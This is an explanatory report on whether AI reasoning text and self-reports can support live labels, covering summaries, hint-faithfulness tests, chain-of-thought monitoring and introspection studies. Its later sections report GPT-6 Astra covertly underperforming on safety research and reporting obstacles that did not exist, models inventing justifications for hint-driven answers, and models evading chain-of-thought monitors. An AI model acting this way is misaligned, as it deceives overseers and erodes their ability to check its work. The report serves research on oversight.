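Anthropic still provides only summaries of the reasoning, according to its documentation from November 2026. An older version, *Extended thinking*, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning but that Anthropic moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models. As of mid-2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that OpenAI also doesn't give access to the raw reasoning and provides a summary only if the developer requests one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar option for summaries of the model's "raw thoughts".

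Open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight gpt-oss models write their chain of thought to an "analysis" channel and their answer to a "final" channel. A builder who needs to compare labels with the original reasoning should probably start with a model like this.

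Even a good summary may describe something that does not appear in the answer. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence. The summary would be accurate if the model considered the idea and dropped it, but a panel member who read it as an explanation of the answer would still be confused.

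There is very little independent evidence on whether the summaries match the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the two for 33 answers that two commercial models gave to maths problems. It found some mismatches, including a summary that covered only the formatting of the answer. The sample is too small to estimate how often summaries go wrong, and a debate about a congestion charge might give different results.

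Summaries can also be missing. In a forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI says this is known behaviour for the company's older o3 models, particularly when the request includes tools, and mentions improvements for newer models. An interface should still show when no reasoning text has arrived, since an empty space could suggest that the model didn't reason.

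Some products also show short progress notes. Several recent Claude models can write one before using a tool, saying what they just found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these notes as messages to the person watching, not as reasoning, and developers receive a summary of each one. One display setting returns only the notes, while another returns them with the reasoning summaries and no way to tell them apart. A builder who wants labels about reasoning should avoid mixing the two. The notes aren't a dependable source of live labels, because the model can skip them and writes fewer when it is working harder.

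OpenAI has a comparable "commentary" marker that separates interim messages from the final answer. It also suggests that developers who want text on screen quickly ask for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning begins. The assistant can use the preamble to describe what it is about to do, but it shouldn't give the "main reason" for an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

A builder with access to the raw text can choose how the second model summarises it. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) includes a prompt for summarising a single marked segment of a chain of thought, in which the summariser must give only that segment's main conclusion and any important figures. With this prompt, unlike the one in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, a label could show that the assistant first leaned against the charge. The screen should then mark that label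 as provisional.

### Talking while the model reasons

Speech leaves less time for this. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) points out that an agent reviewing code in the background can think for several minutes, but a voice assistant can't. One solution is to describe the reasoning aloud as it happens.

In *AsyncVoice Agent* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a backend model works on a problem and sends out its reasoning steps as it writes them. GPT-4o turns the steps into short explanations, which speech software reads aloud. If the user starts talking, the system stops speaking and listens.

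The researchers compared it with two other systems, using 100 queries for each of three kinds of task. One used the same backend but spoke only after the reasoning was complete. The other used GPT-4o alone for both the reasoning and the explanation. The table shows how long each system took to produce its first sound, followed by its score for reasoning quality.

| Task | AsyncVoice | Speaks after reasoning | GPT-4o alone |
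|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.015 s; 92.2 | 9.5 s; 96.4 | 4.6 s; 90.6 |
| Travel planning | 0.015 s; 91.8 | 26.9 s; 96.4 | 12.1 s; 96.7 |
| Research | 0.014 s; 79.5 | 27.2 s; 81.8 | 14.0 s; 72.6 |

The waiting times are impressive, but a large model can hardly write any reasoning in 15 milliseconds, let alone have another model explain it. The listener is therefore unlikely to learn anything from the first sound about how the system is solving the problem. For live annotation, the time until the first informative statement matters more, and the paper doesn't report it.

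AsyncVoice also scored between 2 and 5 points lower than the system that waited to speak. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to limits on length and to outputs designed to be easy to explain, so producing the labels may have interfered with the work they describe.

GPT-4o rated the explanations 4.73 out of 5 on average for consistency with the backend's written reasoning. But GPT-4o had also written the explanations, and it was the backend for the maths tasks, so a human check would be more convincing. Even a perfect score would not show that the written reasoning matched the backend's computation.

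Users can interrupt the explanation to ask a question, but their feedback doesn't yet reach the backend. If a panellist objected that the assistant had misread the briefing, the voice could respond while the reasoning carried on with the same mistake.

Other systems start reasoning before the user has finished speaking. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) reports that overlapping reasoning and tool use with the user's speech made small fine-tuned models 1.6 to 2.2 times faster. A label produced this way should cover the user's whole message. If the shop owner says "I oppose the charge, unless traders get a discount", a label based on the first half would misstate what the assistant was answering.

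In *Interacting with Thoughtful AI*, Liu, Xia and Chen (2025) propose assistants that think continuously, including while other people talk. In their Inner Thoughts system, the AI forms possible contributions during a group conversation and speaks only when one seems worthwhile. In 82% of conversations, participants preferred it to a system that predicted whose turn was next. This supports the method for deciding when to speak, but it doesn't test whether the thoughts explain what the AI then says. A related project, ThinkaloudLM, would show half-formed ideas while users can still change them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a constant stream of thoughts could overwhelm people.

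A separate copy of the model could also write the labels. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes software that runs several copies of one model in parallel and lets them share internal memory, so each can see the others' progress in real time. One copy could speak on the panel while another labelled its statements. The labelling copy would have more information than a second model that reads only text, but its labels would still need testing. If the speaking copy can see the labels, they can influence its reply.

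OpenAI's GPT-Live, a commercial voice model, handles the conversation and passes harder tasks to a slower backend model. When a developer's own application runs the backend, it can return information as a "thinking" update, which GPT-Live can use later without saying it immediately, or as a "commentary" update, which GPT-Live should say aloud. OpenAI's guide to this setup gives no latency figures and advises developers to measure latency on their own tasks.

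The panel would hear one voice, but if they asked GPT-Live why it had recommended a discount, the answer would come from a model that hadn't done the reasoning. In practice, that answer is a second-model label, even if the voice says "I". GPT-Live also paraphrases commentary, so "80% confident" could become "fairly sure". A builder who needs the exact figure should show it on the screen.

Interrupting GPT-Live doesn't stop the backend either. If the moderator changes the question from a full charge to a pilot scheme, the old task may still return a result. OpenAI tells developers to discard results from outdated requests. The software should also discard the labels for those results, or the panel could see the full charge's "confidence: 80%" beside an answer about the pilot.

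## Whether written reasoning names what drove the answer

The chain of thought a model writes before its answer often leaves out something that affected the answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by changing something that affects a model's answer and then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. How often it's missing depends on the model, the kind of influence and, to a worrying degree, how the researchers count. The chain of thought is a convenient source for a label such as "main reason: traffic figures", because the model writes it without being asked, but a second model that copies a reason from it may not show what drove the answer.

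### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In the biased version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers preferred the stockings on the right and never mentioned position.

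Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the chains of thought of Claude models while keeping the questions the same. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the final answer changed. The model was using the text if its answer changed, and could reach the answer some other way if it didn't. The results varied a lot between tasks, as Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me*, so a model's written reasoning can matter for one kind of question and hardly at all for another.

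These tests can mislead in both directions. Barez and colleagues point out that when researchers block one route to an answer, another can take over, so a step may have contributed to the original answer even if the model can reach the same answer without it. Removing a sentence may also leave a chain of thought unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may then change because the text is strange rather than because the sentence mattered.

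Suppose a builder deletes the sentence about the 15% fall in traffic from the panel assistant's chain of thought, and the assistant still argues that the charge would cut traffic. The assistant may still have relied on the figure, because it can read it in the briefing. The test shows only that the assistant didn't need to write the figure down.

### Planted hints

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, brought Turpin's approach to models trained to reason at length. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and from GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. The models answered each question with and without a hint. Some hints gave a user's opinion, for example, while others looked like data about the question. The researchers kept only the cases in which the hint had changed the answer,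 and calculated

mention rate = (answers changed by the hint whose chain of thought mentions it) / (all answers changed by the hint)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a builder can't assume that a long explanation is complete. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but said so less than 2% of the time, and according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they often made up a justification for the wrong answer.

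Young repeated the experiment on a larger sample of 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The total of 41,832 runs matches one run without a hint and one with each type of hint for every model and question. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

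Models mentioned hints based on a user's opinion in 53.9% of the cases where these had changed the answer, the second-lowest rate among the six types of hint. This type is the closest match to the shop owner's objection, but the rate is uncertain. When Young had three different methods classify the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For user-opinion hints, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

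In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. That may be so, but the gap could also arise because answers are much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave eleven models questions with a hint that always pointed to a wrong option, and told them to think step by step. The models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, an even lower rate, with GPT-5.2 at 2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. But this rate includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had little reason to mention it. Mehta also classed seven of the eleven as chat models, so much of the scored text was probably visible working and not a separate chain of thought.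 The result is easier to compare with Young's 28.6% for answers than with Chen and colleagues' 25%.

Mehta's attempts to raise the rate are more useful to a builder. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100%, at a considerable price:

- in 220 trials without any hint, the models still seemed to report one 68.2% of the time
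- accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points
- the models followed the wrong hints more often, by 23.7 points

The false-alarm figure may be too high. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". If the same search scored the trials without hints, it would count a reply like "I notice no hints" as a false alarm. The last result is harder to dismiss, and it matters for live labels. An instruction to report every outside influence draws the model's attention to those influences, so an assistant told to report whether the shop owner had swayed it might give her objection more weight.

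After each answer, Mehta also asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In the ordinary condition, the model said it had noticed a hint in 99.4% of its replies. Mehta treats this as evidence of "deliberate omission". However, this is the kind of leading question Ericsson and Simon warned about. The model can also find the hint by rereading the prompt, whether or not the hint affected its original answer.

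### What a hint test leaves open

A well-run hint test shows that a hint changed an answer and that the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. A builder therefore can't assume that the stated reasons are a full list of causes, but the test doesn't show that those reasons are false.

Suppose the panel assistant's chain of thought includes this line: "Traders may lose custom, so a discount would make the charge easier to accept." The shop owner's objection prompted this concern, which then led to the discount, but the text doesn't record where the concern came from. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) showed that a hint can shape the written steps in this way without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures.

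Written reasoning can also give a false account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its activations, they found that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to the hinted answer. The builder can't extract an accurate label from this derivation, because the model didn't get its answer through the written calculation. The builder could still use the line about traders in a label like "considered: losses to traders", since that label doesn't specify where the idea came from.

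A high mention rate also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Barez and colleagues note that a model may name the hint but write other steps that had no effect, or leave out other causes that nobody tested. A model might also write "the user thinks it's B, but I'll work it out myself" and then choose B because of the user's view. Whether this counts as acknowledging the influence depends on the classifier, which may explain some of the disagreement Young found.

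Results for misleading hints may not carry over to ordinary information either. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The organisers' briefing is meant to be helpful, so an assistant could do well on a test with planted errors and still never mention the briefing.

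A current model can answer many exam questions without writing anything first, so its chain of thought may be little more than a commentary on an answer it would have given anyway. Emmons and colleagues (2025), among others, argue that the text reveals more when the model needs it to do the task, because the written steps are then part of the computation. If they are right, tests on easy questions underestimate how much chains of thought reveal in hard planning or programming. This does little to support the panel, since a modern model can easily write a few sentences in favour of a congestion charge.

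### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think researchers have focused too much on detecting unfaithful explanations. Tests that use misleading hints have fewer failures to detect as models get better at resisting the hints. Mayne and colleagues quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic states that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. They propose asking instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

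In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains the decision. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

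gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of the 30 points available, a score of 30%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5%, equivalent to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

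Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from other models that had made the same decision. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. The models therefore met a standard close to the one Nisbett and Wilson set for people, that their reports should beat the guesses of an informed observer. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A more modest interpretation is that, because the same weights produce a model's explanations and its decisions, an explanation may reflect the model's general habits of judgement without reporting on the particular decision.

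The average includes some bad cases. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a driverless car should do. If the car went straight on, four men would die, and if it swerved, four women would. The model chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

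Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put into words how they weigh the most relevant features. Their wider results suggest this explanation rather than the hidden prejudice that this example seems to show. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education and 1.25 times as likely when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had practically no effect.

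All the tasks were choices between two options, usually based on a short list of facts, whereas a panel discussion is far less structured. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. But a panellist who asks for the assistant's main reason may mostly want to know what would change its position, and prediction is the right test for that.

### Useful, fragile and not an explanation

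Two position papers draw different lessons from this evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe readable reasoning as an opportunity for safety, because a monitor can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that this monitoring, like every other known oversight method, will miss some misbehaviour, and recommend using it alongside the others. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect it.

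Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought on its own doesn't explain an answer. For them, a faithful explanation has to meet four conditions, and the panel assistant shows what each would require:

- *Causal relevance.* If someone replaced "traffic would fall" with "traffic would rise" in the chain of thought, the conclusion should change.
- *Causal dependence.* The assistant should support the charge because of the written reasoning, and not have settled on its position for some other reason.
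- *Completeness.* The reasoning should include every critical cause, so if the shop owner's objection was one of them, it belongs there.
- *Soundness.* The steps should follow from one another.

Barez and colleagues don't ask for a record of every internal calculation, only of the causes that matter. Even so, models often fail to meet the conditions in tests with biased prompts and hints. Barez and colleagues also worry that other researchers overlook this. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning. The share was 40% among the 35 papers on medical AI.

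Some object that this standard is too strict, since people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, which users of chains of thought often don't do. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of the text, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain. The first reply seems the most relevant to a public panel, where a human panellist who claims to rely on a traffic study can expect someone to ask for it.

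The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both, and Barez and colleagues explicitly support using chains of thought for monitoring. Noah Siegel, one of their co-authors, also worked on the positive case for faithfulness. The positions differ in what the text is used for. A monitor can succeed if the reasoning contains some trace of what it is looking for, but a label such as "Main reason: traffic figures" is correct only if the traffic figures influenced the answer more than anything else did. If the label instead reads "the reasoning mentions traders' losses", it claims only what the text can show.

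### Measuring how much a monitor can detect

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, puts a number on this usefulness. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, flags the cases that seem to have a given property, and the score combines two rates:

monitorability score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. Such a monitor has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, which average to 50% but multiply to zero. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

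Suppose the panel assistant gives 100 replies, and reruns show that the shop owner's objection changed 40 of them. A monitor reads the chains of thought and flags 30 of those 40, along with 6 of the other 60. It has caught 75% of the changed replies and correctly left 90% of the unchanged ones unflagged, and its score is the product of those two rates, 0.675. If each flag became a label reading "influenced by an objection", 30 of the 36 labels would be right.

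Suppose the objection changes only 5 replies in 100, and the monitor's rates stay the same. The monitor would flag about 4 of the 5 but also 9 or 10 of the other 95, so more than two thirds of its labels would be wrong, even though its score would still be 0.675. A builder therefore needs to know how common the influence is before showing such labels.

*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test. Some change the input in a controlled way, as the hint experiments do, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. In others, the monitor must identify which method the model followed on problems with known solutions. In the rest, the monitor must predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective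 than watching only actions and outputs. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight*, the tests covered 24 environments, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

This is consistent with the low mention rates, because incomplete reasoning can still be informative. If a model writes that the tests only check one value, a monitor has good grounds to suspect cheating, even if the text never explains why the model would cheat. Similarly, a remark about unhappy traders gives a monitor some evidence even if the reasoning never mentions the shop owner.

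The Russian business outlet Инк reports that, in earlier work by OpenAI, a smaller model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a more capable model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. On a live panel, the longer reasoning would also keep people waiting.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score, which a builder can reuse. It also added a filter for tests that compare changed and unchanged inputs, because random variation between runs in some cases hides the effect of the change. The panel's reruns would have this problem if the assistant offers a discount about half the time regardless of what the shop owner says.

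### The decline during 2026

The warning about fragility soon looked justified. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, calls this a "substantial decrease". According to The Stack, Astra often wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and more of them were empty or nearly empty.

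OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its general tests. The company also found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. But a builder can't rely on the better general behaviour, because a well-behaved assistant that writes little still gives the software little to label. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that OpenAI seems to be playing down how much monitorability Astra has lost.

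When instructed, newer models can shape their reasoning text much more than earlier ones could. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports this of Astra. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' lack of this ability at the time as reassuring.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe a similar trend in the models that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests before release. They conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), gives figures for one such change, models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out any steps. Astra could solve maths problems this way that would take a strong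 competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

This widens the range of questions that Astra can answer without written reasoning. Nobody can convert minutes of competition maths into minutes of debate, but it would be surprising if Astra couldn't work out a short case for a congestion charge without writing anything down.

OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), measures two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there. Models reasoned better without written steps when the base model, which has only learned to predict text, had lower perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.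 Some changes in architecture also went with better reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect. Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading a monitor. OpenAI still expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. Most of the causes it identifies are things developers want for other reasons, so the trend is unlikely to reverse on its own. Deliberate training may help, since Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that an extra training stage improved monitorability in all three models they had degraded for the test.

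The role of architecture is the most contested part. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass its activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token, so it can do more computation without writing more text. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident this design hadn't caused Astra's drop in monitorability, and that it linked the drop to the model's ability to do tasks without putting them into words. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* doubts this. OpenAI's later study makes that doubt easier to understand, because it found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's claim about Astra could still be consistent with that finding if Astra's design isn't one of those changes.

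Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. If other companies adopt looped designs and take them further, models might eventually do all their reasoning out of sight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, made this point to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning fragile.

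In one case, the chain of thought made a monitor worse. Exame describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, and AISI suspects that related models may share blind spots. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning gave the monitor an innocent account of actions it would otherwise have flagged. A second model that writes "main reason" labels from a chain of thought runs the same risk, and a builder can check for it by comparing labels written with and without the reasoning text. GPT-6.2 Astra's own reasoning may be difficult to label this way, since it was better than GPT-6 Astra at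 evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI's researchers noticed a problem in their daily work. When Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The researchers then gave it matched programming tasks under two descriptions. Astra completed about 16% of the required items when the task was described as improving a model's capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. So the description changed the result, but in most of the original sessions the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, commenting on the findings, sees no evidence of a strategy. He thinks a simpler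 explanation is that the model found the tasks suspicious and didn't want to refuse them openly. In some cases the written reasoning contained brief ethical doubts, which fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it.

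## Whether a model can report its own internal states

Some labels, such as "I am unsure about this" and "I am thinking about the traders", describe the model's internal state when it wrote the reply rather than a line of reasoning. The chain of thought can't show whether these labels are true, because the state may not appear in it.

A good guess about an internal state can look exactly like a report of it. Forecasts of shop takings are uncertain, so a second model given only the panel's transcript would probably put "unsure" beside the same sentence as the assistant did. To show that the assistant is reporting its own states, its labels must therefore meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard of being more accurate than an observer's guesses.

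### What a report has to do

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate but fails this condition, because it learned the phrase in training. Third, the state must influence the report through the model's activations, not through text the model has already written. An assistant that rereads its own hesitant sentence and adds "I am unsure" fails this condition, because any reader could infer the same from the text. Fourth, the model must register the state before putting it into words. If a researcher stimulates a network until it produces the word "love", the sentence "I am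 thinking about love" may be only a direct effect of the stimulation. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

Researchers use the term "privileged access" for a model's advantage over an outsider in reporting its own internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, defines it as access to internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from the model's behaviour alone. Researchers can test for it by comparing the model's accuracy with that of an outsider who has the same evidence. They can also change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same, and see whether its report changes.

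### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, took the first approach. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

This early result may not show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the ability came from fine-tuning, and that a model could succeed by simulating its own answer, which needs no representation of its own state. A good simulation would be enough for a label such as "without the objection, I would have argued for the full charge". *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the more awkward problem that two models with different training data or designs may differ in how well they make such predictions, even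 if neither knows anything about itself. The same doubt applies to the finding by Mayne and colleagues that a model's own explanations predict its decisions better than another model's do.

The advantage doesn't extend to everything inside a model, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Models were no better at guessing their own temperature than at guessing another model's.

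### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey used the second approach. The experiment computes a direction v for a word such as "bread", much as Karny and colleagues did for traits such as sycophancy. Adding v to the activations h at one layer, with a strength α, pushes the model towards the concept without changing a word of the conversation:

h′ = h + α · v

Researchers tell the model in the prompt that they can inject "thoughts", then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injection and names the right concept. The model also has to report the injection before it mentions the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from that word.

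Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported a detection in 100 trials with nothing inserted, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the rate were 3%, about 15 of every 16 reports of a state that occurs in one reply in a hundred would be false.

The controls were sensible. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, and it detected random vectors less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength. But when the prompt didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested introspection in just 2 of 50 trials. In one failure, the model denied detecting the inserted concept, "ocean", while mentioning it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

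Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to live labels because it concerns something the model has already said. The software forces an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply. In the next turn, the model disowns the word as an accident. If the software also inserts the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepts the word as intended. The transcript before the model's explanation is the same in both cases, so the explanation must draw on the model's earlier activations. The claim that the word was intended is still false, because the model never chose it.

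### What the replications found

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Both could detect insertions without false alarms, but they were much worse at naming the concept. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen3-235B named, 74.8% were "apple". If the model could detect which concept the researchers had inserted, its wrong answers should at least be related to the right one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is odd and then makes up the content.

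In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how a smaller open model, Gemma3-27B, detects an insertion into its internal states. Some components respond to the insertion and suppress others that produce the answer "No" by default. The base version of the model reported an insertion about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

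| Model | Reports the insertion | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, by layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, by layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

In the last row, which may matter most to a builder, Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, and detection rose about sixfold. A model that reports no unusual state may therefore have learned to deny having states. Two companies' assistants could also differ in how often they write "I am unsure" because the companies trained them to talk about themselves differently.

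The wording of the question matters at least as much. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an earlier turn, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an insertion and 0.2% without. After the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Builders therefore can't assume that a prompt that draws good state reports from one model will work on another.

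### An alarm or a report

The zero false-alarm rates come from trials in which the model had not been altered. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen absurd questions while a concept was inserted. At one of the layers where detection worked best, in 29% of its answers it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real insertions at that layer more often than this, so a habit of agreeing doesn't fully explain its detections. At many other layers, though, it reported insertions into another model as often as into itself.

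Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish tampering with their activations from unusual text. They added a test in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classified these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain this.

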